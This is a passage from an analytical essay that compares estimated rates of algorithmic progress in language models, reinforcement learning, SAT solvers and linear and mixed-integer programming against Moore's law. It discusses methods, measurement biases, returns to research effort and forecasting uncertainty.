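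Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate algorithmic progress at about 3.5× a year. They measure an AI agent's performance by how long humans take to do the software tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. Their estimate is close to the roughly 3× a year usually quoted from the 2024 study.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability to compare models that had never taken the same tests. They estimated how steeply scores on this scale rise with compute, using families of Llama models that Meta had trained by the same method at several sizes. Dividing the yearly gain from better methods by this slope gives the increase in compute that would have produced the same gain. The central estimate is 6× a year, but the Llama 2 family alone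 gives 4× and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20×, largely because extra compute raised scores less in the Llama 3.1 family. The full range is 1× to 50×, so these data don't establish that algorithms improved at all.

The fastest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. For each of several capability levels, the analysis fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The median rate across these lines is 16× a year, and an average weighted towards the levels the author trusts most is 60×. The author expects 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

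Two features of this method raise the estimated rate. First, it uses only record-setting models, so it ignores periods of stagnation, as does the version of Dorner's fit that drops every paper without an improvement. Second, according to Epoch AI, the lines are often fitted to only a few points and occasionally give absurd results, such as 30,000× a year.

The method also measures how quickly developers match performance that someone has already reached, which can be much easier than reaching it first. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute. The second developer saves this compute only because someone else had already trained the larger model. OpenAI's rerun of its Dota 2 training needed less compute for a similar reason.

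### How much comes from better data?

A model trained on well-chosen text needs less compute to reach a given score, and most estimates count this as algorithmic progress. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren (2025) argues that this makes the term misleading. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often AI-written text, and they spend billions of dollars on data.

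Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026) combined publicly known training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same period and compared the resulting models on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests. At 10¹⁹ operations, newer text made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Moore's law implies an eightfold gain over those six years, so on this evidence progress in data outpaced chips but progress in recipes did not.

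Here too, the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains. Multiplying them gives 44, but the 2025 recipe with 2025 text was only about 15 times as efficient as the 2019 recipe with 2019 text, a doubling every 18 months. The experimenters expect filtering to matter less for large models, because mediocre text does them little harm. They also point out that many recipe changes helped keep very large training runs stable, a benefit that doesn't appear in small ones. Recipes could therefore account for a larger share of the gain in a larger experiment.

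*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) reaches a similar view by adding up published results. It estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, changes to the core learning algorithm have produced less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. As a check, it compares OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 with nanochat, a small language model that matches it. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat $73, roughly 600 times less. One plausible breakdown is sixfold from cheaper hardware, fivefold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from more efficient software and eightfold from better data. These factors are guesses chosen to fit the total. If they are about right, algorithmic efficiency doubled only every three years.

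| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, including data, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 8 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2023 budget | Pre-training without data, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | 11 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 10¹⁶ operations | Pre-training without data, about a decade | 1.35× | 28 months |
| Dwarkesh Podcast, recipes and data | Small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 18 months |
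| Dwarkesh Podcast, recipes only | Small models, 2019–2025 | 1.24× | 39 months |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Length of software tasks | 3.5× | 7 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Combined benchmarks | 6× (1× to 50×) | 5 months |
| MIRI | Catching up, with post-training, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | 2 to 3 months |

In February 2026, before the data experiment appeared, Epoch AI weighed most of this evidence and made a best guess of 10× a year for all training, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Even the low end of that interval is faster than Moore's law. The estimates slower than Moore's law all concern small models and exclude better data. For a developer who trains large models and can use any available text, progress has almost certainly been faster than Moore's law. It is much less certain that new learning algorithms alone, tested on a small model, have improved as fast as Moore's law.

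### Small benchmarks in reinforcement learning

None of these experiments involved Atari games or simulated robots, so applying their results to those tasks is an inference. Most of the algorithms Dorner compared used small networks by today's standards, so his doubling times may not hold for larger ones.

Dorner's method probably avoids the illusion of progress in the mixture-of-experts example. He holds the score fixed, so switching to a better algorithm produces a single jump at that score, which doesn't increase as training runs later grow. However, his rates apply only to the scores he chose. If a new method's advantage grows with scale, a higher threshold would show a larger gain. This may partly explain the wide gap between the rates at Hopper's two thresholds, although Hopper's scoring rules are a simpler explanation.

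Small benchmarks can also favour the wrong methods. A test that stops after 400,000 frames would probably have shown no benefit from distributional learning, which helped Rainbow only later in training. Progress on Atari 100k, which was rapid before 2021 and has been slow since, is therefore weak evidence about reinforcement learning with large training budgets. A method that learns more from two hours of play may give no advantage after two hundred.

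The choice of baseline could also matter. Sample efficiency on Atari rose faster when measured from DQN than from Rainbow, but the two comparisons cover different periods and thresholds, so the baseline may not be the cause. Still, someone who already uses a recent agent should expect a smaller improvement from the next one than the trend since DQN suggests.

In one respect, the game benchmarks measure algorithmic progress more cleanly than the language-model data do. An Atari game gives the same experience to any agent that plays it the same way, so researchers can't improve results by collecting better text, as they can with language models. Agents do choose which parts of the game they see, but that choice is part of the algorithm. Reinforcement learning on language models lacks this advantage. Beren attributes its recent success partly to pre-training data, which made models good enough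 to earn some reward from the start instead of searching blindly for it.

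## Logic solvers and linear programming

Programs that solve logic and planning problems have a longer record than deep learning, and many of the old ones still run. Researchers can therefore compare software with hardware directly by running old programs on a new computer and new programs on an old one. In one such experiment on logic solvers, twenty years of better algorithms helped about as much as twenty years of better hardware. For planning problems, published doubling times range from 13 months to more than six years, partly because studies differ in how they count problems that the old programs could not solve.

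### New solvers on a 1999 computer

A SAT solver takes a logical formula with true-or-false variables and looks for values that make the formula true, or proves that there are none. Since n variables allow 2ⁿ combinations of values, the solver has to rule out many at a time. Modern solvers do this by working out which choices caused a contradiction and adding a rule that excludes that combination from the rest of the search.

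Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, set up a contest between two teams. One team consisted of three solvers from 2016 and 2019 on a computer from 1999, with a 467 MHz Pentium III processor. The other consisted of three solvers from 1996 to 2003 on a 2019 server. Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 problems. For comparison, they also ran each team's solvers on the other computer:

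| Solver | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp, 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff, 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege, 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| **At least one old solver** | **87** | **124** |
| Glucose, 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL, 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19, 2019 | 77 | 195 |
| **At least one new solver** | **124** | **198** |

On average, a new solver on the old computer solved 94 problems, and an old solver on the new computer solved 80. The solvers in each group together solved 124 different problems. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware.

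The two kinds of progress also reinforced each other. Better hardware and better solvers each added 37 problems on their own to the 87 solved originally, but together they added 111. Faster hardware helped some solvers much more than others. Siege solved 56 more problems on the new computer, while Grasp solved only three more. MapleSat19 was the best of the new solvers on the 2019 computer and the worst on the 1999 one, perhaps because its developers had tuned it for modern machines.

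### Why swapping computers needs fewer assumptions

Comparing Dorner's doubling times with Moore's law requires assuming that both kinds of progress are roughly exponential, choosing a measure of hardware, and deciding how to weigh a saved sample against an extra transistor. The crossed design avoids all three steps. It gives both teams the same problems and time limit, and measures both gains by the number of problems solved. The hardware gain is the improvement the solvers actually get from the newer machine. The comparison works whether progress was steady or came in a single jump.

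However, the tie shows only that the two gains were about equal on these problems, not how large they were or when they happened. Another set of problems or another time limit could change the result. Fichte and colleagues avoided problems that were too easy for modern solvers or too large for the old computer. They also tested only single-core solvers and allowed each 512 MB of memory, although the new server had 128 GB, so the comparison leaves out much of the hardware progress since 1999.

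In their work estimating returns to research, Erdil and colleagues list a doubling time of two years for SAT solvers. They say they inferred it from Moore's law and the abstract of the time-leap study, which describes algorithmic progress as having at least as much impact as hardware progress. The figure therefore matches Moore's law by construction and is not independent evidence of whether algorithms have kept up with it.

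A doubling every two years may also be too fast an estimate. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) found in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* that unchanged optimisation software ran only about 20 times faster on a modern processor than on a Pentium III, whereas Moore's law implies a 1,000-fold gain over twenty years. If SAT solvers benefited similarly from new hardware, equally large algorithmic gains would mean a doubling every 4.6 years.

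Competition results also suggest a slower rate. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) compared the best times on 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in consecutive SAT competitions between 2007 and 2011. The average solving time fell 19% a year, so speed doubled every 3.3 years. *The SAT Museum* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues) compared historical and modern solvers on the same hardware and found a "remarkable improvement" over 30 years. It disputes some researchers' claim that SAT solving has had no major breakthrough in almost two decades.

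### Thirteen months or six years?

A linear program is the problem of finding the cheapest or most profitable plan when all costs and limits are proportional to the quantities chosen. A refinery might use one to decide how much of each crude oil to buy. A mixed-integer program also requires some quantities to be whole numbers, as when a company is choosing which coal mines to close and each mine must either close or stay open.

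A mixed-integer solver first ignores the whole-number rule and solves the resulting linear program. If the solution is to close 0.4 of a mine, the solver splits the problem into one version where the mine closes and one where it stays open, and continues with each. It abandons a branch when even the best plan there would be worse than one it has already found. Better methods can therefore save a lot of work by avoiding branches. On one problem that Koch and colleagues tested, the number of branches examined fell from 687,056 to 915.

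The fastest widely quoted rate comes from *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012). Bixby ran twelve versions of the commercial solver CPLEX, released between 1991 and 2007, on 1,892 real-world problems, using identical computers and a limit of 30,000 seconds per problem. Multiplying the average speedups from one version to the next gave a factor of more than 29,000. The largest step was a tenfold speedup in 1998, when CPLEX's developers added many ideas that researchers had published over the previous thirty years. A newer solver, Gurobi, was initially about as fast as the last of these CPLEX versions and became 16 times faster by 2012. Together, the two gains amount to a speedup of about 470,000 times, which *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* gives as a doubling every 13 months. Moore's law gives a gain of about 1,500 times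 over the same 21 years.

Koch and colleagues found much slower progress. They ran solvers from around 2001 and 2020 on the same modern computer and compared the fastest solver from each period on each problem. Among problems that both generations could solve within a day, the new solvers were about nine times faster on linear programs and about 50 times faster on mixed-integer programs.

| Comparison | Period | Gain | Doubling time |
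|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer, Bixby | 1991–2012 | 470,000× | 13 months |
| Mixed-integer, Koch and colleagues | 2001–2020 | 50× | 43 months |
| Linear, Bixby | 1988–2004 | 3,300× | 16 months |
| Linear, Koch and colleagues | 2001–2020 | 9× | 76 months |
| Hardware, as measured by Koch and colleagues | 2001–2020 | 20× | 56 months |

The often-repeated comparison between 13 months and six years involves different types of problem and different periods. Linear programming also had a fast phase, but Bixby reports that the standard algorithms hardly improved after 2004, so most of the years that Koch and colleagues studied fall in the slow phase. The slowdown may not be permanent, since experts also considered these methods mature in the mid-1980s, shortly before the 3,300-fold gain.

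Progress may have resumed with methods designed for GPUs, which none of the leading solvers used in 2020. *GPU-Accelerated Algorithm Hedging for Linear and Quadratic Programming* (2026) introduces a GPU solver that was 2.1 to 2.6 times as fast as one of Gurobi's standard methods on 992 linear programs. Such a gain reflects both algorithmic and hardware progress, because the algorithm is fast only on GPUs.

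Hernandez and Brown point out that Bixby was the chief executive of Gurobi and had an incentive to show large gains. The choice of test problems can also bias the measured gains upward or downward. Problems usually enter a collection because they are difficult, which leaves later solvers room to improve, but users also avoid posing problems that current solvers cannot handle. Developers have since tuned their solvers to the public test sets, which favours newer solvers.

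### How unsolved problems change the result

Bixby's method of multiplying successive speedups also raises the total. In a comparison cited by Koch and colleagues, Lodi tested the first and last of the same CPLEX versions directly against each other, again with a 30,000-second limit. The average speedup on 1,734 problems was only 68-fold, a doubling every 32 months, which is slower than Moore's law.

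An invented example shows how the two methods can give different results. An easy problem takes 1,000 seconds with version 1 and 100 seconds with versions 2 and 3. A hard problem exceeds the 30,000-second limit with versions 1 and 2 and takes 3,000 seconds with version 3. Bixby's method leaves out problems that neither version in a comparison can solve, so the speedup from version 1 to version 2 is based only on the easy problem and is 10. From version 2 to version 3, the speedup is 1 on the easy problem and 10 on the hard one, with a geometric mean of 3.2. Multiplying the speedups from the two steps gives 32, although comparing versions 1 and 3 directly gives a speedup of 10 on each problem.

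The direct comparison, by contrast, probably understates the speedup at 68-fold, because it counts each unsolved problem as taking 30,000 seconds, the time limit. The first CPLEX version solved only 15% of the problems within that limit, and the last solved 67%. If a problem would have taken the first version a year, counting it as 30,000 seconds leaves out most of the gain. Finding the true speedup would require letting the old version run until it finished.

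Koch and colleagues show how much these choices matter. Of the 240 mixed-integer problems in their newest test set, 149 defeated every old solver for a full day. The new solvers needed an average of 104 seconds for them. The 50-fold speedup leaves these problems out, and including them can produce almost any result:

| Time limit | Time counted for an unsolved problem | Apparent gain | Doubling time |
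|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 37× | 46 months |
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 335× | 29 months |
| 24 hours | 10 days | 1,647× | 22 months |
| 24 hours | 100 days | 8,125× | 18 months |

Koch and colleagues therefore recommend separately reporting the speedup on problems that both generations can solve and the number of newly solvable problems. The same difficulty arises with Dorner's thresholds when they are set at scores that DQN never reaches.

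The choice of hardware measure can also reverse the result. The 50-fold algorithmic gain for mixed-integer programs is larger than the 20-fold hardware gain that Koch and colleagues measured, but far smaller than the 1,000-fold gain that Moore's law implies. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a 780,000-fold algorithmic gain between 1991 and 2015 and a 570,000-fold hardware gain between 1993 and 2015. These two gains are close, but Moore's law implies only about a 4,000-fold gain over 24 years.

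### How typical are these fields?

Grace examined SAT solving, game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research (which includes mixed-integer programming) and machine learning. She concluded that algorithmic gains had been roughly 50% to 100% as large as hardware gains. If these percentages compare growth on a logarithmic scale and hardware follows Moore's law, algorithms doubled in efficiency every two to four years.

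She warns that even this may be optimistic, because people tend to report on problems where progress has been fast, and qualities that are easy to measure may improve faster than others. She trusts competition results more than examples picked afterwards. One SAT problem in a collection meant to illustrate progress took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 2001. This 180,000-fold speedup, some of it perhaps from better hardware, is far larger than the competition results would suggest.

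Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, tried to avoid this bias by starting from 57 textbooks. They identified 113 families of algorithms, each for one problem such as sorting a list, and traced how the worst-case number of steps had fallen. About half the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year.

The rate depends on the size of the problem. Replacing a method that takes n² steps with one that takes n log₂ n saves a factor of 100 when n is a thousand, but 33 million when n is a billion. The same discovery therefore counts as much faster progress for users with more data:

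| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

Even at a billion items, the median algorithm family improved more slowly than hardware. Sherry and Thompson cite this variation in criticising a 2010 report by the US president's science advisers. The report said that algorithmic gains had "vastly exceeded" gains in processor speed in many areas, but it relied on data from linear solvers alone. Sherry and Thompson's method covers only exact algorithms and worst cases. It would miss most of the progress in linear programming since 2001, which came from better engineering with little new theory, and it does not apply to neural networks.

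### A crossed experiment for reinforcement learning

Chess players have already tried the crossed design on game-playing programs. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano proposed comparing the 1995 computer chess champion with a recent one, each on both old and new hardware. For the old hardware, he would choose whichever modern program works best on a small machine. *Measuring hardware overhang*, an earlier test by hippke, found that the modern program Stockfish can play on a 1994 PC processor at the level of Deep Blue, the supercomputer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Neural-network chess programs did less well on slow hardware.

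For reinforcement learning, researchers could train DQN and a recent Atari agent such as BBF on both a 2015 GPU and a current one. All four combinations would play the same games, chosen in advance, and researchers would count the games in which each reached a fixed score. They would need to tune each combination equally carefully on other games, since settings that suit a 2015 GPU may leave most of a current one's capacity unused. Adding an agent and a GPU from around 2019 would show whether progress was steady.

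The experiment would need two versions, because the result probably depends on which resource is scarce. The first would give every combination the same training time and unlimited simulated play. If a leading chip from 2015 is 40 times slower than one from 2023, as the 18-month doubling time implies, BBF's 10 hours per game on half a GPU would become about eight days on the older chip. DQN originally took 9.5 days to reach a similar level of play, which might shrink to about a day on a newer GPU, even if its small network achieved only a quarter of the possible speedup. Better hardware would then help more than better algorithms at DQN's level of play, although better algorithms could still help more at scores DQN never reaches.

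In the second version, each agent also gets only two hours of play per game, as if it were learning on a real machine. A faster GPU could then help DQN only by allowing more updates per sample or a larger network. Even Kielak's retuned Rainbow reached a median of only 20% with this much play, so the new algorithm would almost certainly win on either GPU.

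## Comparing the rates across the cases

In most of the cases so far, the doubling time for algorithms is shorter than the 24 months of Moore's law. The exceptions all come from logic and optimisation solvers.

| Case | Resource counted | Threshold | Period | Data points | Doubling time | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, Dorner | Frames | DQN's median score, 57 games | 2015–2020 | 13 algorithms | 11 months (10 to 18 at four thresholds) | Nobody retuned DQN |
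| Robot control from states | Simulator steps | Two scores on each of five tasks | to 2020 | 10 trends | 11 months on average (5 to 24) | Rate depends on the score chosen |
| Robot control from images | Simulator steps | Three scores on each of four tasks | 2018–2020 | 12 trends | 5 months on average (4 to 9) | Weak first algorithm, short period |
| Rainbow, retuned | Agent steps | Median of 20%, 26 games | 2017–2020 | 2 | 7 to 9 months | Only the settings changed |
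| Atari, DQN to EfficientZero | Frames | DQN's median score, 26 games | 2015–2021 | 2 | 9 months | Nobody retuned DQN |
| Atari, Rainbow to BBF | Frames | Rainbow's score after 80 million frames | 2017–2023 | 2 | 16 months | Rainbow's curve had flattened |
| Go, AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero | Operations | AlphaGo Zero's strength | 2017–2018 | 2 | 2 weeks to 4 months | Uncertain dates and compute |
| Go, AlphaZero's method to KataGo | GPU time | ELF OpenGo's strength | 2017–2020 | 2 | 2.5 to 6 months | ELF may have wasted compute |
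| Dota 2 | Operations | OpenAI Five's strength | 2018–2019 | 2 | 25 days to 4.5 months | Same algorithm, run again |
| Image recognition, retrained networks | Operations | AlexNet's accuracy | 2012–2019 | 6 networks | 16 months | AlexNet kept its old training schedule |
| Image recognition, statistical fit | Operations | Any accuracy, by formula | 2012–2022 | over 100 networks | 9 months (4 to 25) | Noisy data |
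| Language-model pre-training | Operations | Any loss, by formula | 2012–2023 | 231 models | 8 months (5 to 14) | Gains depend on scale |
| SAT competitions | Running time | Same problems solved | 2007–2011 | 189 problems | 40 months | Short period |
| Mixed-integer programs, Bixby | Running time | Same problems solved | 1991–2012 | 12 versions of CPLEX, then Gurobi | 13 months | Multiplied speedups |
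| Mixed-integer programs, Koch and colleagues | Running time | Same problems solved | 2001–2020 | 2 generations | 43 months | Omits newly solvable problems |
| Linear programs, Koch and colleagues | Running time | Same problems solved | 2001–2020 | 2 generations | 76 months | Omits newly solvable problems |

The table has no row for reinforcement learning on language models because no public data yield a doubling time for it. It also omits the experiment that swapped old and new SAT solvers between computers, because that experiment did not measure a rate. It found only that solvers and hardware had contributed about equally to progress.

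### What the comparison assumes

A doubling time below 24 months means that algorithms progressed faster than hardware only if:

- both rates concern the same resource, or resources with a known exchange rate
- the threshold stays fixed and stands for a performance that somebody wants
- both rates cover the same years
- the tasks are as fair a sample of algorithms as the hardware measure is of hardware
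- both trends are roughly exponential.

Algorithmic progress and hardware progress reduce the cost of the same resource in Go, Dota 2, image recognition and language-model pre-training, where better algorithms need fewer arithmetic operations and better chips make each operation cheaper. The resource is also the same for solvers, where better algorithms reduce running time. It is different for Atari and robot control, where better algorithms reduce the number of samples needed.

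The threshold for solvers is the most meaningful, because a correct solution is as useful today as it was in 2001. Playing strength at Go is nearly as meaningful a threshold. DQN's score and AlexNet's accuracy are fixed thresholds too, but hardly anyone still wants a system that only just reaches them. The threshold for the retuned Rainbow, 20% of human performance, was never a useful level of play.

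Comparing algorithms with hardware over the same years can change which appears to improve faster. Mixed-integer solvers had a doubling time of 43 months between 2001 and 2020, shorter than the 56 months measured for hardware over those years but longer than under Moore's law. For Atari, operations per dollar since the early 2010s are a closer match than transistor counts, and their doubling time of 30 months makes algorithmic progress look faster by comparison. The Go and Dota 2 intervals are too short for this kind of comparison because hardware improves in bursts.

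Task selection is a weakness in nearly every row. Dorner argues that popular benchmarks are somewhat representative because they attract the field's attention. He also preferred moderately difficult tasks with many levels of partial success, because more algorithms reach a threshold on them and they leave room for improvement. These criteria make sense for measuring a trend, but they exclude tasks on which nobody made progress. The fairest samples are Sherry and Thompson's textbook algorithms and, to a lesser extent, the SAT competitions, and both show slower rates of progress.

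Image recognition comes closest to an exponential trend, with five successive records in seven years. Progress on Atari paused for a long time, and progress in linear programming slowed after 2004. If the trend in control from images had continued, an agent would soon have had to learn to walk from a single sample. Comparing only two systems can't show whether a trend is exponential.

No case meets all five conditions. The retrained image-recognition networks meet most of them and show efficiency doubling every 16 months, clearly faster than Moore's law. The comparison that swaps SAT solvers meets almost as many and doesn't assume an exponential trend, but the result is a tie between algorithms and hardware. The sample-efficiency results for reinforcement learning fail the most basic condition because they don't measure computation, which is what chips provide.

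### Is the comparison still worth making?

The best reason to compare the rates is that both multiply what a fixed budget buys. If algorithms need half as many operations and each operation costs half as much, the same result costs a quarter as much. The growth rates therefore add up, and the combined doubling time T follows from

1/T = 1/T_algorithms + 1/T_hardware

Algorithmic efficiency in image recognition doubles every 16 months and operations per dollar double every 30 months, so the combined doubling time T is 10.4 months. Over five years, algorithms contribute a factor of about 13 and hardware a factor of 4, which makes the same accuracy 54 times cheaper to reach. Algorithms account for 65% of the doublings. Someone deciding whether to wait for better chips or pay for better algorithms needs this comparison, even though one gain comes from physics and the other from mathematics.

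This argument applies to sample efficiency only when collecting samples makes up most of the cost, as it does on a robot. In that case, better algorithms matter more than faster chips, even if algorithms improve slowly.

The best argument against comparing the rates is that better hardware helps with every task, while a better algorithm often helps with only one. Suppose a laboratory divides its computing equally among ten tasks. Chips that halve the price of computing cut its costs by 50%, but an algorithm that halves the computing needed for one task cuts them by only 5%. Both would count as one doubling in the table above. Erdil and colleagues raise a related problem: the resources needed to beat a narrow benchmark can fall sharply while there is less progress on a broader one. For example, MBPO succeeded on only one version of the Hopper robot.

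The difference in breadth is one of degree. The Transformer improved many applications, and new hardware does not help all programs equally, as with the old SAT solvers. Still, the objection limits the table to showing that algorithms outpaced hardware for a user of a particular task. A claim about algorithms in general needs a broad sample of tasks. In the broadest one available, Sherry and Thompson's, fewer than half of the algorithm families improved faster than hardware, even on very large problems.

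### Counting the researchers

Doubling times also leave out how much research it took to achieve them. A field may progress quickly because its ideas are easy to find or because thousands of people have started looking for them. Economists separate the two with a model by Charles Jones, which Erdil and colleagues apply to software. If A is efficiency and I is research effort, then

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

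Here θ is a constant, λ describes how much additional research speeds up progress, and β describes how much harder progress becomes as efficiency rises. If A and I both grow exponentially, the left side is constant, so λ times the growth rate of I must equal β times the growth rate of A. The returns to research are therefore

r = λ/β = growth rate of A / growth rate of I

With r = 2, efficiency doubles twice each time effort doubles, while an r below 1 means that effort has to grow faster than efficiency.

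Erdil and colleagues estimate r for four fields and use Dorner's 11 months as the rate for reinforcement learning. They measure effort by the number of different authors who published on each subject, according to the OpenAlex database. The figures below for growth in authors are calculated from their simple ratios.

| Field | Efficiency doubles every | Authors double every | r, simple ratio | r, median of full model | 90% interval |
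|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 13 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 18 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 24 months | 100 months | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 76 months | 114 months | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

Adjusting for research effort changes the ranking. SAT solvers move from third place to first, because their modest progress came from a research community that grew by less than 9% a year. Computer vision improved faster than reinforcement learning but falls behind it, because it attracted new authors faster still. Linear programming's doubling time is seven times as long as reinforcement learning's, but its returns to research effort are about two-thirds as high.

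SAT solvers' first place is doubtful because their two-year doubling time is an assumption taken from Moore's law. With the 40-month doubling time that Grace found in competitions, the simple ratio falls from 4.2 to 2.5. If solvers only matched the 20-fold hardware gain that Koch and colleagues measured on optimisation software, it falls to 1.8, barely above the ratio for reinforcement learning.

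The intervals are wide because there is only one observation for each field, its average rate of progress. One observation cannot determine both λ and β, so Erdil and colleagues start from a deliberately vague prior under which r lies between 0.03 and 37.5 with 90% probability. For reinforcement learning, the observation narrows this range to 0.46–3.67. The narrower range is informative, but it depends on the model being right, which cannot be tested with a single observation.

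Effort is just as hard to measure. The author count for reinforcement learning covers the whole field, but few of those authors worked on learning Atari games from fewer frames. In a young field, a narrow count usually grows faster than a broad one because it starts near zero. If the number of people working on sample efficiency doubled every 9 months instead of every 18, r would be about 0.8. Dorner saw renewed interest in learning from few samples in 2019, so the true r may well be lower than the median of 1.58.

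### A check on Stockfish

The data on the chess program Stockfish are much better. Its developers test proposed changes on a public platform called Fishtest, which provides a daily record of effort and 255 measurements of progress. Erdil and colleagues convert playing strength into efficiency using the known benefit of extra computing time, so a gain of about 99 rating points counts as one doubling of efficiency.

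Efficiency grew 55% a year and the number of tests 23% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives r = 2.4. When Erdil and colleagues fit the full model, which allows for random fluctuations and sudden jumps, they get r = 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If the full model is correct, the simple ratio is almost three times too high.

The two methods give different results because the simple ratio is valid only once growth has settled at its long-run rate. With r = 0.83 and effort growing 23% a year, Stockfish's long-run rate would be about 19%, far below the 55% observed, so according to the model it was still in an early, fast phase. Reinforcement learning was also a young field between 2015 and 2019, so its simple ratio could be too high as well. Correcting an error of the same proportion would reduce that ratio from 1.66 to about 0.6, which is still inside the interval in the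 table.

Even the Stockfish result doesn't prove that testing caused the progress, because volunteers may run more tests when the program is improving quickly, and Erdil and colleagues could not correct for this. The simple ratio is sometimes close to the full model's estimate. For productivity in the whole US economy, the ratio gives 0.27 and the full model gives 0.25. But the number of researchers and productivity rose so closely together that 67 years of data contain only about as much information for separating λ from β as three independent observations.

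### Moore's law took more and more researchers

Hardware progress also depended on growing research effort. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that keeping transistor counts doubling every two years took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Effort therefore doubled about every ten years, so r is about 5. By this measure, hardware did much better than reinforcement learning, although it improved more slowly per year.

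The figures are not strictly comparable because Bloom and colleagues measure effort as research spending divided by researchers' wages, not as the number of authors. Erdil and colleagues cite Guzey and others, who argue that Bloom and colleagues' results change under other reasonable measures of effort, especially for Moore's law.

If the difference is real, it matters most when a field stops growing. With constant effort, the Jones model implies that each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the one before. For reinforcement learning, the median estimate of β is about 1. If its research community had stopped growing in 2019, the next three doublings of sample efficiency would have taken 16, 32 and 63 months. For hardware, r = 5 implies a β of about 0.2 (if λ is 1), and the next three doublings would take 26, 30 and 34 months. Sample efficiency would therefore improve faster than hardware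 during the first doubling, but more slowly from the second onward. This is very uncertain, because the 90% interval for β in reinforcement learning runs from 0.2 to 3.9, and at the low end its progress would slow about as gradually as hardware's.

### Stating uncertainty with four data points

Research on forecasting technology offers a better way to express uncertainty than listing possible errors. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested a simple forecasting method on the historical costs of 53 technologies. They repeatedly chose a past date, forecast later costs using only the data available by then, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Steady exponential improvement was common but not universal. Solar modules became about 2,330 times cheaper between 1956 and 2013, while the cost of coal showed no long-term trend over 150 years and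 nuclear electricity became two to three times more expensive.

Farmer and Lafond use a random walk with drift, a model that also suits a record of best results such as the one for Atari. Each year, the logarithm of the cost changes by a constant amount (the drift) plus a random amount, and later changes start from the new level. They found that this model forecast better on average than an ordinary trend line, particularly over short periods.

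Uncertainty about a forecast then has two sources. Random changes accumulate over the years ahead, and the drift itself is uncertain because it comes from a limited past. If K is the typical random change in one year, a forecast τ years ahead from T years of data has the variance

K² × (τ + τ²/T)

Four results for matching DQN's median score on Atari show what this means in practice.

| Date | Agent | Frames needed | Doublings since the previous result | Doublings expected at a steady rate |
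|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | DQN | 200 million | – | – |
| November 2016 | He and colleagues' agent | 10 million | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| October 2017 | Rainbow | 7 million | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| November 2021 | EfficientZero | 0.4 million | 4.1 | 5.4 |

The drift is 1.33 doublings a year, equivalent to a doubling time of 9 months. The gaps between the last two columns imply that K is about 1.3 doublings, as large as the drift. The standard error of the drift is K/√T, or 0.49 doublings a year. Moore's law corresponds to 0.5 doublings a year, so the drift is 1.7 standard errors above it.

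That is weak evidence, because K is estimated from only three changes. The 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 3.5 months to no progress. If every rate was equally plausible beforehand, there is about a 12% chance that the underlying rate was slower than Moore's law. The series also ends on the day of a big improvement, which biases the estimated rate upward. If nobody had beaten EfficientZero's 0.4 million frames by August 2026, the average doubling time would be 15 months, and the chance of a rate slower than Moore's law would rise to about 30%.

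These percentages are about whether the 500-fold gain came from an underlying pace faster than Moore's law or from a few lucky breakthroughs close together, not about the gain itself. The answer determines what to expect next. A forecast from November 2021 would have been a 100-fold gain in five years, with a range of 7-fold to 1,300-fold within one standard error. The real uncertainty is larger, because the calculation ignores DQN's poor tuning and the different sets of games.

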